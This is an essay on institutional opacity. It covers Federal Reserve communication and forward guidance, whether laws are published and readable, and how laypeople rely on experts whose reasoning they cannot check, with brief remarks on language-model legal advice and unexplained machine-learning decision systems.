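On February 4, 1994, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee announced an interest-rate decision straight after a meeting for the first time, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). It raised its key rate for the first time in five years, and the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 2.4 percent that day. Alan Greenspan, chair from 1987 to 2005 by Rugaber's dates, never explained a decision to reporters on the record. Ben Bernanke began holding press conferences in 2011, and Jerome Powell later held one after every meeting.

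By then the committee was also telling people about decisions it had yet to make. Such public statements about likely future interest rates, called forward guidance, work because the Fed sets only a very short-term rate, while mortgages and company loans follow longer-term ones. A two-year rate is roughly the average of this year's one-year rate and the one that investors expect next year. If both are 4 percent, the two-year rate is about 4 percent. If the Fed convinces investors that it will cut to 3 percent next year, the two-year rate falls to about 3.5 percent now. In August 2011 the committee said bluntly that it expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least through mid-2013.

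Since 2012 the Fed has also published the "dot plot" four times a year, a chart on which each policymaker places an anonymous dot where he or she thinks rates should go. Saphir (2026) notes in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that, as policymakers themselves concede, the chart does not show how each person's forecasts for jobs and inflation led to the dot. The 19 policymakers may also have different reasons for their dots, so the committee as a whole may not have a single reason to give.

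Openness also changed the committee's own discussions. After 1976 Fed staff kept taping meetings to help them write shorter minutes, and most members did not know that typed transcripts survived. When this came out in 1993, the Fed agreed, under pressure from Congress, to publish them after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), used this change as a natural experiment. They used software to measure which topics each member raised in the transcripts, and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to make, with veterans. After 1993 the newer members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, with more numbers and a wider range of topics. In the discussion of interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to what others were saying, which supports the argument for closed meetings that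 publication inhibits debate. But colleagues also took up newer members' topics more often than before, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

### When a public signal can do harm

The Fed's lawyers had argued in the Merrill case that differing guesses cushion the market. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin formalized a related worry in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone wants to act in line with some unknown fact, such as next year's inflation, and to match what others do, as traders do when they profit by guessing where other traders will push a price. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. A signal's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, measures how reliable it is. The public signal has precision a, each private signal has precision b, and people put weight r,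 between 0 and 1, on matching each other.

1. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b).
2. Someone who also wants to match others knows that they have all seen the public signal, so it is a better guide to their behavior than her private one. When everybody reasons like this, the weight on the public signal rises to a/(a + (1 − r)b).
3. Errors in private signals differ from person to person, but an error in the public signal pulls everyone the same way. With the weights from step 2, the average squared distance from the truth is (a + (1 − r)²b)/(a + (1 − r)b)².
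4. Morris and Shin judge welfare by this distance alone, because in their model what one person gains by matching others, somebody else loses.
5. A more precise public signal is more accurate, but it also draws people into relying on it more. Differentiating the expression in step 3 shows that the extra reliance does more harm than the accuracy does good only when a is below b(2r − 1)(1 − r).

This threshold is positive only if r is above one half, and it is largest at r = 3/4, where it equals b/8. Setting b to 1 and r to 3/4 gives the case most favorable to Morris and Shin:

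| Public precision (a) | Weight that accuracy alone would justify | Weight people actually give | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

When a public signal is very poor, people give it three times the weight it deserves and end up further from the truth than they would without it. The harm shrinks as the signal becomes more precise, and above a precision of one half the signal leaves people better off.

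Svensson replied in 2006 with a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con*. He observed that making the public signal more precise lowers welfare only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as an individual's private information, which is unlikely for a central bank with hundreds of economists. He also showed that having no public signal is better only when a is below b(2r − 1), which is always less than b. A central bank that knows as much as a typical individual therefore raises welfare by speaking, however much people want to match each other. Michael Woodford had already pointed out in 2005 that Morris and Shin's result depends on step 4. If coordination itself has value to society, better public information always helps.

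The condition is further from holding for some disclosures than for others. Nobody outside can know the committee's current instructions better than the committee does, so the model gives no reason to hide the document that Merrill wanted. The case is less clear for economic forecasts. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Fed's unpublished inflation forecasts had been better than commercial ones, but the retired investment economist Martin Barnes, a guest writer in Kotok's *The Fed* (2026), thinks that the Fed's forecasts rarely differ from the consensus and add little. Morris and Shin's argument may apply best to the dots, because investors can easily mistake these guesses about future decisions for promises. Even then, the bank could explain the guesses better instead of withholding them.

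### The reversal of 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, thinks investors have come to depend too much on the Fed's guidance. After his first meeting, on June 17, the committee cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 and left out any hint about its next move. Warsh did not submit a dot, so the chart had 18 instead of 19. He also set up five task forces, one of them to review the Fed's communications, including the dots and the press conferences.

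One of Warsh's arguments is Volcker's from 1984, that guidance ties policymakers to a path while the data change. Mahedy (2026), in the blog post *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, is scathing about how Warsh has managed the changes but agrees that published forecasts had begun to constrain committee members. Warsh's other argument is that the Fed learns from market prices, and learns nothing new from them if investors only repeat what it has told them.

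By contrast, George Pearkes, a market strategist whom Rugaber interviewed, expected more volatile markets and mortgage rates perhaps a quarter of a percentage point higher than they would otherwise be. The ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.43 to 4.49 percent on the day of the June meeting and fell back the next day, but these changes are too small to settle the question. The economist David Andolfatto agreed with dropping guidance but wanted the Fed to replace it with a contingency plan describing how it would respond to events. Economists call this a reaction function, and Goodfriend had argued in 1986 that traders could interpret one perfectly well.

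Investors spent the summer without it. Duncan Weldon's *Clearer communications* (2026), for the Clark Center Forum, describes their confusion in July, when bond traders were waiting to hear from Warsh, who wanted to learn from the bond market. Warsh partly gave way on August 28 in a speech at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He set out six principles, including that the 2 percent inflation target is fixed, and said that with inflation at 3.7 percent the Fed's main concern should be prices. He still refused to say what the Fed would do next. Barnes thinks even this pressure for triggers was misguided, since other factors always matter. He may be right that no precise rule exists. If so, the Fed is not hiding one, and anyone demanding a reaction function is asking officials to make up their minds in advance, not just to disclose what they think.

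In October Warsh announced that the Fed would vote on interest rates less often. Gerlach's *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (2026) gives the schedule as eight votes in 2026, seven in 2027 and six in 2028, with the remaining meetings devoted to strategy. William English, a former Fed official quoted in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), objected that the further apart the decisions are, the more the Fed needs to explain itself between them.

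The communications review had produced no published framework by mid-November. Warsh had said in June that he would not be surprised to see one by the end of the year, but according to Mahedy, Warsh was hedging in late October about what the task forces would deliver and when. A chair can reduce the Fed's communication without new rules, but only to a degree, because the other 18 policymakers give their own speeches. Campbell (2026), in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*, reports that they have been speaking increasingly often for decades.

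### What reaches a household

Almost everyone in these disputes is thinking of investors. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (2023), Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Edward Knotek and Raphael Schoenle surveyed US households daily around August 2020, when the Fed announced that it would let inflation run above 2 percent for a while to make up for years below it. They found that the minority who had heard any news about monetary policy grew very slightly, and that the increase faded within days. People who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy. Explaining the new strategy to a random group changed their expectations no differently than explaining the old one.

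Some people don't know the Fed's strategy because they have other priorities and never look it up, which is not a case of opacity. The respondents who heard the news about it and still could not identify it are a clearer case of lay incomprehension. In another experiment, with nearly 20,000 people, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber found that reading the committee's whole statement moved inflation expectations about as much on average as being told the inflation target. Reading a newspaper article about the meeting moved them about half as much.

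So cutting 209 words from the statement probably removed very little that most households used. The cut mainly affected traders, journalists and economists, who read the statement closely and sometimes explain it to everybody else. Households may still be harmed indirectly, through mortgage rates or because fewer outsiders can check the Fed on their behalf.

The Fed chose to delay the directive, to stop keeping detailed minutes and, in 2026, to drop its guidance. Between 1994 and 2012 it reversed much of its older secrecy without inventing new ways to explain itself, as the remedy test predicts for deliberate secrecy. Publishing more did little for households, whose difficulty was lay incomprehension, and a single plain sentence about the target helped them as much as the full text. Trained outsiders could still check the Fed despite both kinds of opacity, and Rost accordingly uses central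 banks as an example of a bounded asymmetry between those who govern and those who are governed. Merrill's six experts understood the Fed's case well enough to dispute it, although the judge felt unable to choose between them.

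## Laws that bind people who never read them

Households can ignore what the Fed publishes because it doesn't require them to do anything. Laws, however, bind even people who have never read them, and courts in most countries don't accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. In return, legal thinkers have long held that rulers must promulgate laws, or make them public, so that the people they bind can know them.

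Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, made promulgation part of the definition of law. In the English translation on New Advent, a law is "an ordinance of reason for the common good", which whoever has care of the community makes and promulgates. He reasons that a law is a kind of measure, that a measure works only when someone applies it to what it measures, and that a ruler applies a law to people by telling them about it. He considers the objection that laws also bind people who missed the announcement, and replies that the law binds them in so far as others tell them of it or can tell them. Most of the later argument about unread laws is about whether people could have been told.

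The Roman emperor Caligula met the requirement to publish laws in form only. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Caligula*, he proclaimed new taxes without publishing the text, and many people broke the law because they did not know its wording. When the public demanded to see it, he put it up "in a very narrow place and in excessively small letters" so that nobody could copy it. The detail lawyers like best, that he hung the tablet high up, comes from Cassius Dio, who wrote about a century later. By the remedy test this was deliberate secrecy, even though the text was on public display. Preventing copying mattered more than the tablet's height, because one legible copy could have informed much of Rome.

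### King Rex and the unread code

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller imagined a well-meaning ruler, King Rex, who tries to reform the law and fails in eight ways. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them in order. Rex finds that he cannot formulate general rules, so he decides each dispute as it comes. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to settle each year's disputes once the year is over and to explain his reasons then. He publishes his next code, but nobody can understand it, not even lawyers. Later versions contradict themselves, then demand the impossible, then change from day to day. When the text finally stops changing, Rex's judgments have nothing to do with it.

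Fuller thought that a total failure in any one of these ways leaves a country without a legal system, not just with a bad one. The last failure is the hardest for a citizen to detect, because she can read and understand the published code and still not know the rule officials apply. *Secret Law* (2018), an article about rules the US government keeps from the public, points out that Fuller nevertheless allowed for secret law in cases of "grim necessity".

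Fuller argued that laws should be published even though hardly anyone reads them. He thought it was enough if one person in a hundred looks up the rules of her trade, because she is entitled to know them and nobody can identify her in advance. Other people then copy those they believe to be better informed. Publication also lets the public criticize laws and makes it harder for officials to ignore them.

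The argument about copying is stronger for some laws than for others. A builder can see how the firm next door puts up its scaffolding, but someone filling in a disability form cannot see how her neighbor did it, and the neighbor's condition is probably different anyway. Fuller's last two reasons apply more widely, because one journalist or lawyer who reads a statute can object on behalf of people who have never heard of it.

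Celano's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* starts from a stricter ideal, that the law should be common knowledge, so that everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. If a state sent every citizen the laws in a sealed envelope, he argues, everyone would know the law, but it would still not be public, because nobody would know that the others knew it. He then concedes that citizens of modern states know little law and that expecting more would be unrealistic. He settles for common knowledge of roughly how laws are made and where the official record is, provided that people can find out the rest with a lawyer's help.

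This weaker requirement also gives him a defense of the rule that ignorance is no excuse. He thinks it unjust to punish someone for breaking a rule she had no way to learn. But if the state has made its rules accessible, it can presume that her ignorance is her own fault. This defense depends on access, so it gets weaker as lawyers get more expensive.

### What people know about their own law

People can answer survey questions about the law correctly by guessing. Someone who has never read any criminal law will still say that theft is a crime. *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, 2001) got around this problem by surveying 203 residents of Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota, each of which had departed from most other states on some point of criminal law. Wisconsin, for instance, requires a bystander who sees a crime to help the victim or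 call for help, and most states do not. If people knew their own state's law, residents of the state with the unusual law should have answered differently from everyone else.

According to the review journal Jotwell, people did not know the law that applied to them on three of the study's four topics. Their beliefs about the law tended to follow their own sense of what it ought to be. With about fifty people per state, the study could have missed a small difference. It also covered only rules that people were likely to guess wrong, so it is better evidence of how people form beliefs about the law than of how often those beliefs are wrong.

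A broader test, a 1973 mail survey, gives a similar impression. It asked 600 Michigan residents 22 true-or-false questions, mainly about criminal and consumer law, and they got 15 right on average. Someone who knew only eight of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also average 15.

The errors can also lean in one direction. Pauline Kim's two studies, which Jotwell also describes, found that workers in several states overestimated how much the law protects them from being fired. In most of the United States, an employer can fire someone without a good reason. A worker who thinks otherwise has no reason to ask for protection in her contract, and will probably discover her mistake only when she loses the job.

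Conscience is a fairly good guide to the law on theft and assault, but not to the law on benefits or tax, because nobody can work out by moral reflection that the deadline for an appeal is thirty days.

A short, plain statute that nobody has read is a borderline case of opacity. Wisconsin's duty to help is not hidden, and anyone there could understand it in a minute, but residents have no particular reason to suspect that it exists. *Secret Law Revisited* distinguishes law that gets little notice, which is not secret and need not be a problem, from obscure law, which leaves citizens without information they need. The line between them depends on what is at stake. If a rule can deprive people of their liberty or income, the state should do more than put the text on a website. It should notify them when the rule is about to matter, as road authorities already do with speed limits.

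### Whether the concepts or the sentences are hard

Other laws are hard to understand even for people who look them up. One explanation is that law, like organic chemistry, depends on specialized concepts that laypeople would have to be taught. Another is that lawyers write badly, in which case the laws need editing.

Eric Martínez, a lawyer and cognitive scientist, tested these explanations with Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). They first compared contracts with other kinds of writing in a collection of about 10 million words, of which the contracts made up about 3.5 million, according to MIT News. The contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitals and center-embedded clauses, which are clauses that interrupt another clause in the middle. Here is an invented example:

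- *Embedded:* The claimant, if the office, having received the form that section 4 requires, does not reply within thirty days, may appeal.
- *Plain:* The claimant must send in the form that section 4 requires. If the office does not reply within thirty days, the claimant may appeal.

Both versions contain the same ideas, but a reader of the first has to remember the claimant and then the office while waiting for their verbs.

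The researchers then gave 108 people contract excerpts with and without these features. People, including practiced readers, understood and remembered less of the versions that had them. Center-embedded clauses reduced recall the most, which points to the limits of working memory more than to missing concepts.

*Even lawyers do not like legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2023) found that lawyers, too, remembered and understood less of a contract in legal style than of a plain one with the same meaning. They rated the plain contracts as just as enforceable, and preferred them. These findings count against explanations such as that lawyers use legalese to impress each other or need it for precision. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes its survival mainly to convenience and tradition, since contract lawyers copy from templates that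 save time and seem safe.

Templates cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a later study that The Living Library summarizes, the same researchers asked 286 people to write texts, and those who had to write official laws produced more convoluted prose, even without a template. The researchers' "magic spell" hypothesis is that people use strange language to signal that a text has authority, as they would with a spell.

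So bad drafting is at least part of the reason laypeople struggle to understand the law. The remedy test should include rewriting, because one rewrite helps every later reader, whereas a teacher or translator has to start again with each person. But getting legal texts rewritten is hard. President Nixon called for federal regulations in layman's terms in the 1970s, and Congress passed the Plain Writing Act in 2010. Neither had much effect.

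Rewriting also has limits. The experiments tested whether people understood a passage, which is easier than knowing how a court will apply it. A child could understand "You may use reasonable force to defend yourself", but to know what "reasonable" covers, a reader needs a century of decided cases or someone who has read them. Specialist concepts may therefore matter a great deal for understanding the law even if they matter little for understanding the sentence.

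### Codes too large for anyone to survey

The Underground Thomist quotes James Madison's 1788 warning that electing their lawmakers would help people little if the laws were "so voluminous that they cannot be read". The US Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules that federal agencies issue under statutes, had passed 175,000 pages by 2025. At two minutes a page, a lawyer reading forty hours a week would need almost three years to finish it, by which time much of it would have changed. In May 2025 the US president complained in an order that probably nobody, including the Justice Department, knew how many crimes these regulations create, and he told the agencies to list them.

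*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) tracked federal statutes in the United States and Germany over two and a half decades. It treated each country's statutes as a network of nested parts joined by cross-references, and found that both networks had grown greatly in size and complexity. Cross-references make a code harder to read than its length suggests. If a section refers to five others and each of those refers to five more, a careful reader may need to read 30 further sections to understand the first.

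Katz and colleagues call the expansion of the welfare state, along with the taxes that pay for it, the main driver of the law's growth. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), which adds regulations and covers 1998 to 2019, leaves the causes to future research. The claim is safest to read as a description of where the growth happened. It still matters here because much of the new law concerns people who claim benefits, few of whom can pay for a lawyer.

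Specialists can read any part of a code this size, but none can survey all of it. Its opacity is therefore more like the scattered knowledge in a large office than like inscrutability, and it can mislead the government too. In the early 1930s federal agencies had no single place to publish their rules. When oil companies challenged production limits before the Supreme Court, it emerged that an amendment had accidentally deleted the clause that made exceeding them an offense. The Court noted in January 1935 that the people affected, the prosecutors and the lower courts had all been unaware of this. A few weeks earlier, *Government in Ignorance of the Law* had called for better publication in the Harvard Law Review. It opens with a quotation whose author had never heard of a tyrant cruel enough to punish people for disobeying laws he had kept from them, although Caligula had done so. Congress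 created an official gazette, the Federal Register, later in 1935.

Better indexes solved that problem, and language models are now a stronger tool because they can search all 175,000 pages and put the relevant section into ordinary words. People seem ready to use them. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 laypeople in all. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. Their willingness does not show that the advice was good.

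Such tools bring Celano's sealed envelopes closer to reality, since each person gets an explanation that nobody else sees. Two neighbors may receive different accounts of the same rule. They can still resolve the difference by going to the published text, or to a court that will read it. This is a reason to keep the official text readable, however good the explanations become.

### Different messages for citizens and officials

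*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen 1984) argues that the law sometimes benefits from a gap between what officials and citizens know about it. The paper distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials what to do about people's behavior. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "imprison thieves" is a decision rule. Dan-Cohen thinks that whether the two should match is a question of policy, though lawyers usually treat them as two sides of one rule.

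Meir Dan-Cohen imagines a society in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms and hear different messages, which he calls acoustic separation. His example is duress, the defense that someone committed a crime because of a threat. If the public knows about the defense, people under pressure may give in too easily. If the law has no such defense, judges must punish people for doing what the judges might have done themselves. Acoustic separation removes this dilemma because the public hears only that the act is a crime, while judges hear that they should excuse anyone who acted under duress.

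Dan-Cohen claims only that some messages reach officials more easily than they reach the public, not that real societies keep the two audiences completely separate. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges could exploit this by announcing in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while excusing ignorant defendants in technical language about the mental element of the offense. The opinion is public and a lawyer could translate it, so by the remedy test this is lay incomprehension, but it has the effect of secrecy. According to Dan-Cohen, such strategies may arise without anyone planning them.

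He also argues that such an arrangement doesn't wrong anyone by surprising them, since no one complains about being spared a punishment they expected. This argument addresses the trial but not what happens before it. Suppose a gang forces a woman to carry drugs by threatening her son. If she believes the courts will show her no mercy, she may be afraid to go to the police afterward, or may plead guilty to a charge that a judge would have dismissed.

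Whether she learns of the defense in time depends on whether she has a lawyer. Lawyers undermine the separation in the thought experiment because they can hear what is said in both rooms. In practice, acoustic separation would mostly keep the law from people without lawyers. Dan-Cohen notes that the public might also guess the decision rules from the pattern of verdicts. A legislature could try to meet Thompson's condition for defensible secrecy by openly debating whether to have unadvertised excuses, but the debate would make the public aware of them.

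Dan-Cohen considers selective messages compatible with the rule of law, though he says this does not make them legitimate. Celano finds even the compatibility debatable. The duress example is the favorable case because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. When the hidden rule is harsher, citizens can be punished under a rule they had no way to know, as they could be under Caligula.

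### An unread statute and an unexplained model

Suppose the disability agency replaces its points system with a machine-learning model and publishes the model in full, but nobody can explain its scores. Most applicants never read the old rules and won't read the model either, so they may seem to have lost nothing.

Applicants may even get better advance warning from a model than from a written standard. If the agency lets people run the model, an applicant can enter her details and see her score before she applies, whereas a lawyer interpreting the phrase "substantial help" could only have given her an estimate. But the score holds only for the exact facts she entered, as the reader who replied to Felten warned. That may be enough for a single application, but it would work poorly for criminal law or tax, where people need to know in general which acts to avoid before they have anything specific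 to enter.

A fixed text also helps people after the decision. *Secret Law* gives the example of a driver at a traffic stop, who can know what the police may do and so contest what they did. In the same way, the applicant can argue that the nurse who ticked "some help" misapplied the rule, because the rule exists separately from the nurse's decision. The agency could keep its model fixed too, but if the rule is simply whatever the model outputs, she can challenge only the facts in her file, not how the model applied the rule to them. Rex's last failure, a gap between the published rule and the actual judgments, would be impossible only because there would be no separate rule to compare the judgments with.

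She could still attack the model as a whole, for instance by showing that it scores women lower than men with the same disabilities. Testing for such patterns takes data and skill, but reading case law takes skill too. Advisers who disagree about a statute can point to the disputed words and ask a court to decide what they mean. If they disagree about why the model refused her, they can run more tests, but there may be no reason that anyone could state.

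All of this depends on the applicant finding an adviser, because without one the statute helps her little more than the model would. Even if she finds one, she usually has to take the advice on trust. In *Woe Unto You*, his 1939 attack on the legal profession, the Yale law professor Fred Rodell observed that people who happily argue with a trained economist will follow their lawyer "unquestioning and meek".

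## Relying on experts whose reasoning one cannot check

A client who follows her lawyer's advice without question may still be acting reasonably. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that people can have good reasons to believe something they could not defend, or even understand, if they have good reasons to trust someone who can. He was writing about knowledge in general, but governments that act on the advice of doctors, engineers or economists ask citizens for the same kind of trust.

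### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig, a philosopher, imagines two people. An expert has evidence for some claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and a layperson does not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The layperson can have good reason to think that the expert has done the research the question needs.
2. She then has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim.
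3. She can have these reasons even if she could not do the research, judge it or understand it.
4. It is therefore rational for her to believe the claim.
5. If she preferred her own opinion, she would be replacing a better-informed judgment with a worse one, so on this subject she should not make up her own mind.

He defends step 4 by arguing that, without it, only checked beliefs would be rational. Since nobody can check more than a few of their own beliefs, people would then become less rational as their society learned more.

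Step 5 is more demanding, because the layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. Hardwig does allow her to refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgment or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

Hardwig also holds that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. This is debatable, because if doctors are more likely to warn about smoking when it is harmful, their warning is evidence of harm, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. But as Hardwig points out, most of his argument holds either way, because the layperson's reasons still depend on the expert's.

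A more damaging objection is that experts may not judge better than other people. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or than chance. But Hardwig claims an advantage for experts only on questions that sustained research helps to answer. Research helps to answer whether smoking causes cancer, but it may not help to predict whether a country will be in recession in three years, and governments ask experts about both.

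### Experts who rely on other experts

Scientists, like laypeople, often rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, a co-author, told Hardwig that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for.

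Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

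The knowledge behind the paper was as scattered as the reason for a refused disability claim, but the physicists had a way to combine it. A few of them wrote a draft, and then the team met to argue about the analysis. Nobody in the Arkansas department was responsible for piecing together the reason for a refusal.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Hardwig has little advice for a layperson whose experts disagree. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

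A patient who cannot read the research, and whose doctors have all learned the same mistake, is a hard case for this list. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes as much tissue as possible, because they believed it made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Suppose that before those trials a woman sees two surgeons, and one recommends the radical operation and the other a smaller one.

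She cannot judge their medical claims, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how they argue. If one surgeon answers every point and the other keeps running out of answers, the first probably knows more. That inference would mislead her here, because the first surgeon has a simple theory, that removing more tissue leaves less cancer behind, and the second may have only doubts. Goldman also warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

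Most other surgeons would also side with the first one. Goldman uses probability theory to show that this may be worth little, because a second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose the woman starts with even odds that the radical operation is better. Suppose also that a surgeon would recommend it 80 percent of the time if it were better and 40 percent of the time if it were not. One recommendation raises the probability to 67 percent. The effect of another depends on how the second surgeon arrived at it:

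| Second surgeon | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Probability after both opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Learned from the same textbooks | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| Always follows the first | 100% | 100% | 67% |

A thousand followers would still leave her at 67 percent. The surgeons who favored radical mastectomy may not have been copying one another, but a mistake in their shared theory affected them all. To know which row of the table applies to her, the woman would need to know how the surgeons formed their opinions. Levy argues that this takes expertise too, because scientists have to rely on one another and how much they should do so varies by field. People who reject a consensus can always call it groupthink, as climate contrarians do, and a novice cannot easily tell whether they are right.

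Credentials would protect her from quacks but not from this mistake. A certificate shows only that established surgeons were satisfied with a candidate's grasp of what they consider fundamental, which in this case included the mistake.

As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be due to companies paying for studies of their more promising drugs, but it is large enough to make the source of funding worth checking. The woman could find out whether either surgeon earns more from the operation he recommends. Comparing the two would not reveal a bias shared by the whole profession, though. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what novices should do when all the experts may be biased,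 and suspects that novices are often in this situation.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The woman could ask how many of each surgeon's patients were alive after five years. But a surgeon who takes milder cases will have a better record, and a patient who survives the radical operation cannot know whether she would have survived the smaller one. The records are informative only when someone compares similar patients, as the trials did.

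Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria help least when people don't know whom to trust or already trust the wrong side. He seems right about the patient, who would probably have chosen the wrong surgeon. The criteria are more useful to a regulator or a hospital, which can demand the comparison she could not make.

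### Cognitive islands

Track records help only where outsiders can recognize success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can recognize success in it and "subtle" if not. Car repair is obvious because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious because people can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the licenses the profession awards even if they cannot follow its calculations. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Working reactors are therefore decent evidence that particle physicists know their subject, though weaker evidence for their claims about charmed particles, on which no reactor depends.

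A cognitive island is a field that is subtle and has no link to an obvious one, so only experts can recognize experts. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples, and he suggests that macroeconomics may be subtle too. He also describes near-islands, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests of expertise exist but are obscure. Teaching is the usual way to help laypeople understand a field, but it helps less on an island because a complete beginner cannot tell a good teacher from a bad one.

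Most people are not complete beginners, however, least of all in morality. Nguyen describes a student whose adviser keeps giving him arguments that he had not thought of but accepts on reflection. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more. But people who choose advisers this way rely on their own judgment, and if it is bad enough, they will choose advisers who make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can trap people who are careful and honest.

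For a government, the more serious problem is that people with different views will trust different experts, so they cannot settle a dispute by agreeing on whom to ask. Nguyen observes that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but not on which economists are best. The judge in Merrill's case against the Federal Reserve had a similar difficulty choosing between Milton Friedman and the Fed's officials. If macroeconomics is close to being an island, a judge with a little more training might not have done much better. Value choices in technical advice are even harder to check, since a perfect record of predictions is no evidence that an adviser's values are good.

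### Skills that experts cannot put into words

Experts cannot always follow their own reasoning either. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, yet usually cannot say how they recognize it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In his account, a person relies on the details of a face while attending only to the whole. He thought the same was true of skills, and that performers who focused entirely on their separate movements would be unable to perform.

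Similarly, a radiologist may see that a shadow on a scan looks wrong without being able to list what is wrong with it. The remedy test gives an odd result here, because a trainee who sits beside her for a few years may learn to spot such shadows without either of them being able to explain how. Colleagues can still test her judgment by comparing it with biopsy results.

Tacit knowledge also limits what offices can achieve by keeping better records. The nurse who ticked "some help" could write down her reason at the time, but if she relied on cues she could not name, her explanation would be incomplete or partly invented. Even then, the applicant would have a stated reason to dispute.

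### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Sometimes no expert has the explanation, even tacitly. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is full of such cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for about half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Structural engineers, by contrast, can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand nearly all the causes involved, and people tend to expect the same of doctors.

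London argues that doctors' theories are often less reliable than their trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although a drug can fail for reasons other than a bad theory. In one trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where doctors understand so little about causes, and he uses this to defend accurate machine-learning systems that nobody can explain. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes his position as a consistency argument, in which doctors should judge such systems by the same standards of evidence as other treatments.

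When no one can explain how a drug works, a randomized trial can still show whether it does. Researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so any large difference in results probably comes from the drug. A statistician can check this reasoning without knowing any chemistry. Researchers still do not understand how lithium works, for example, but trained people can follow the evidence that it does.

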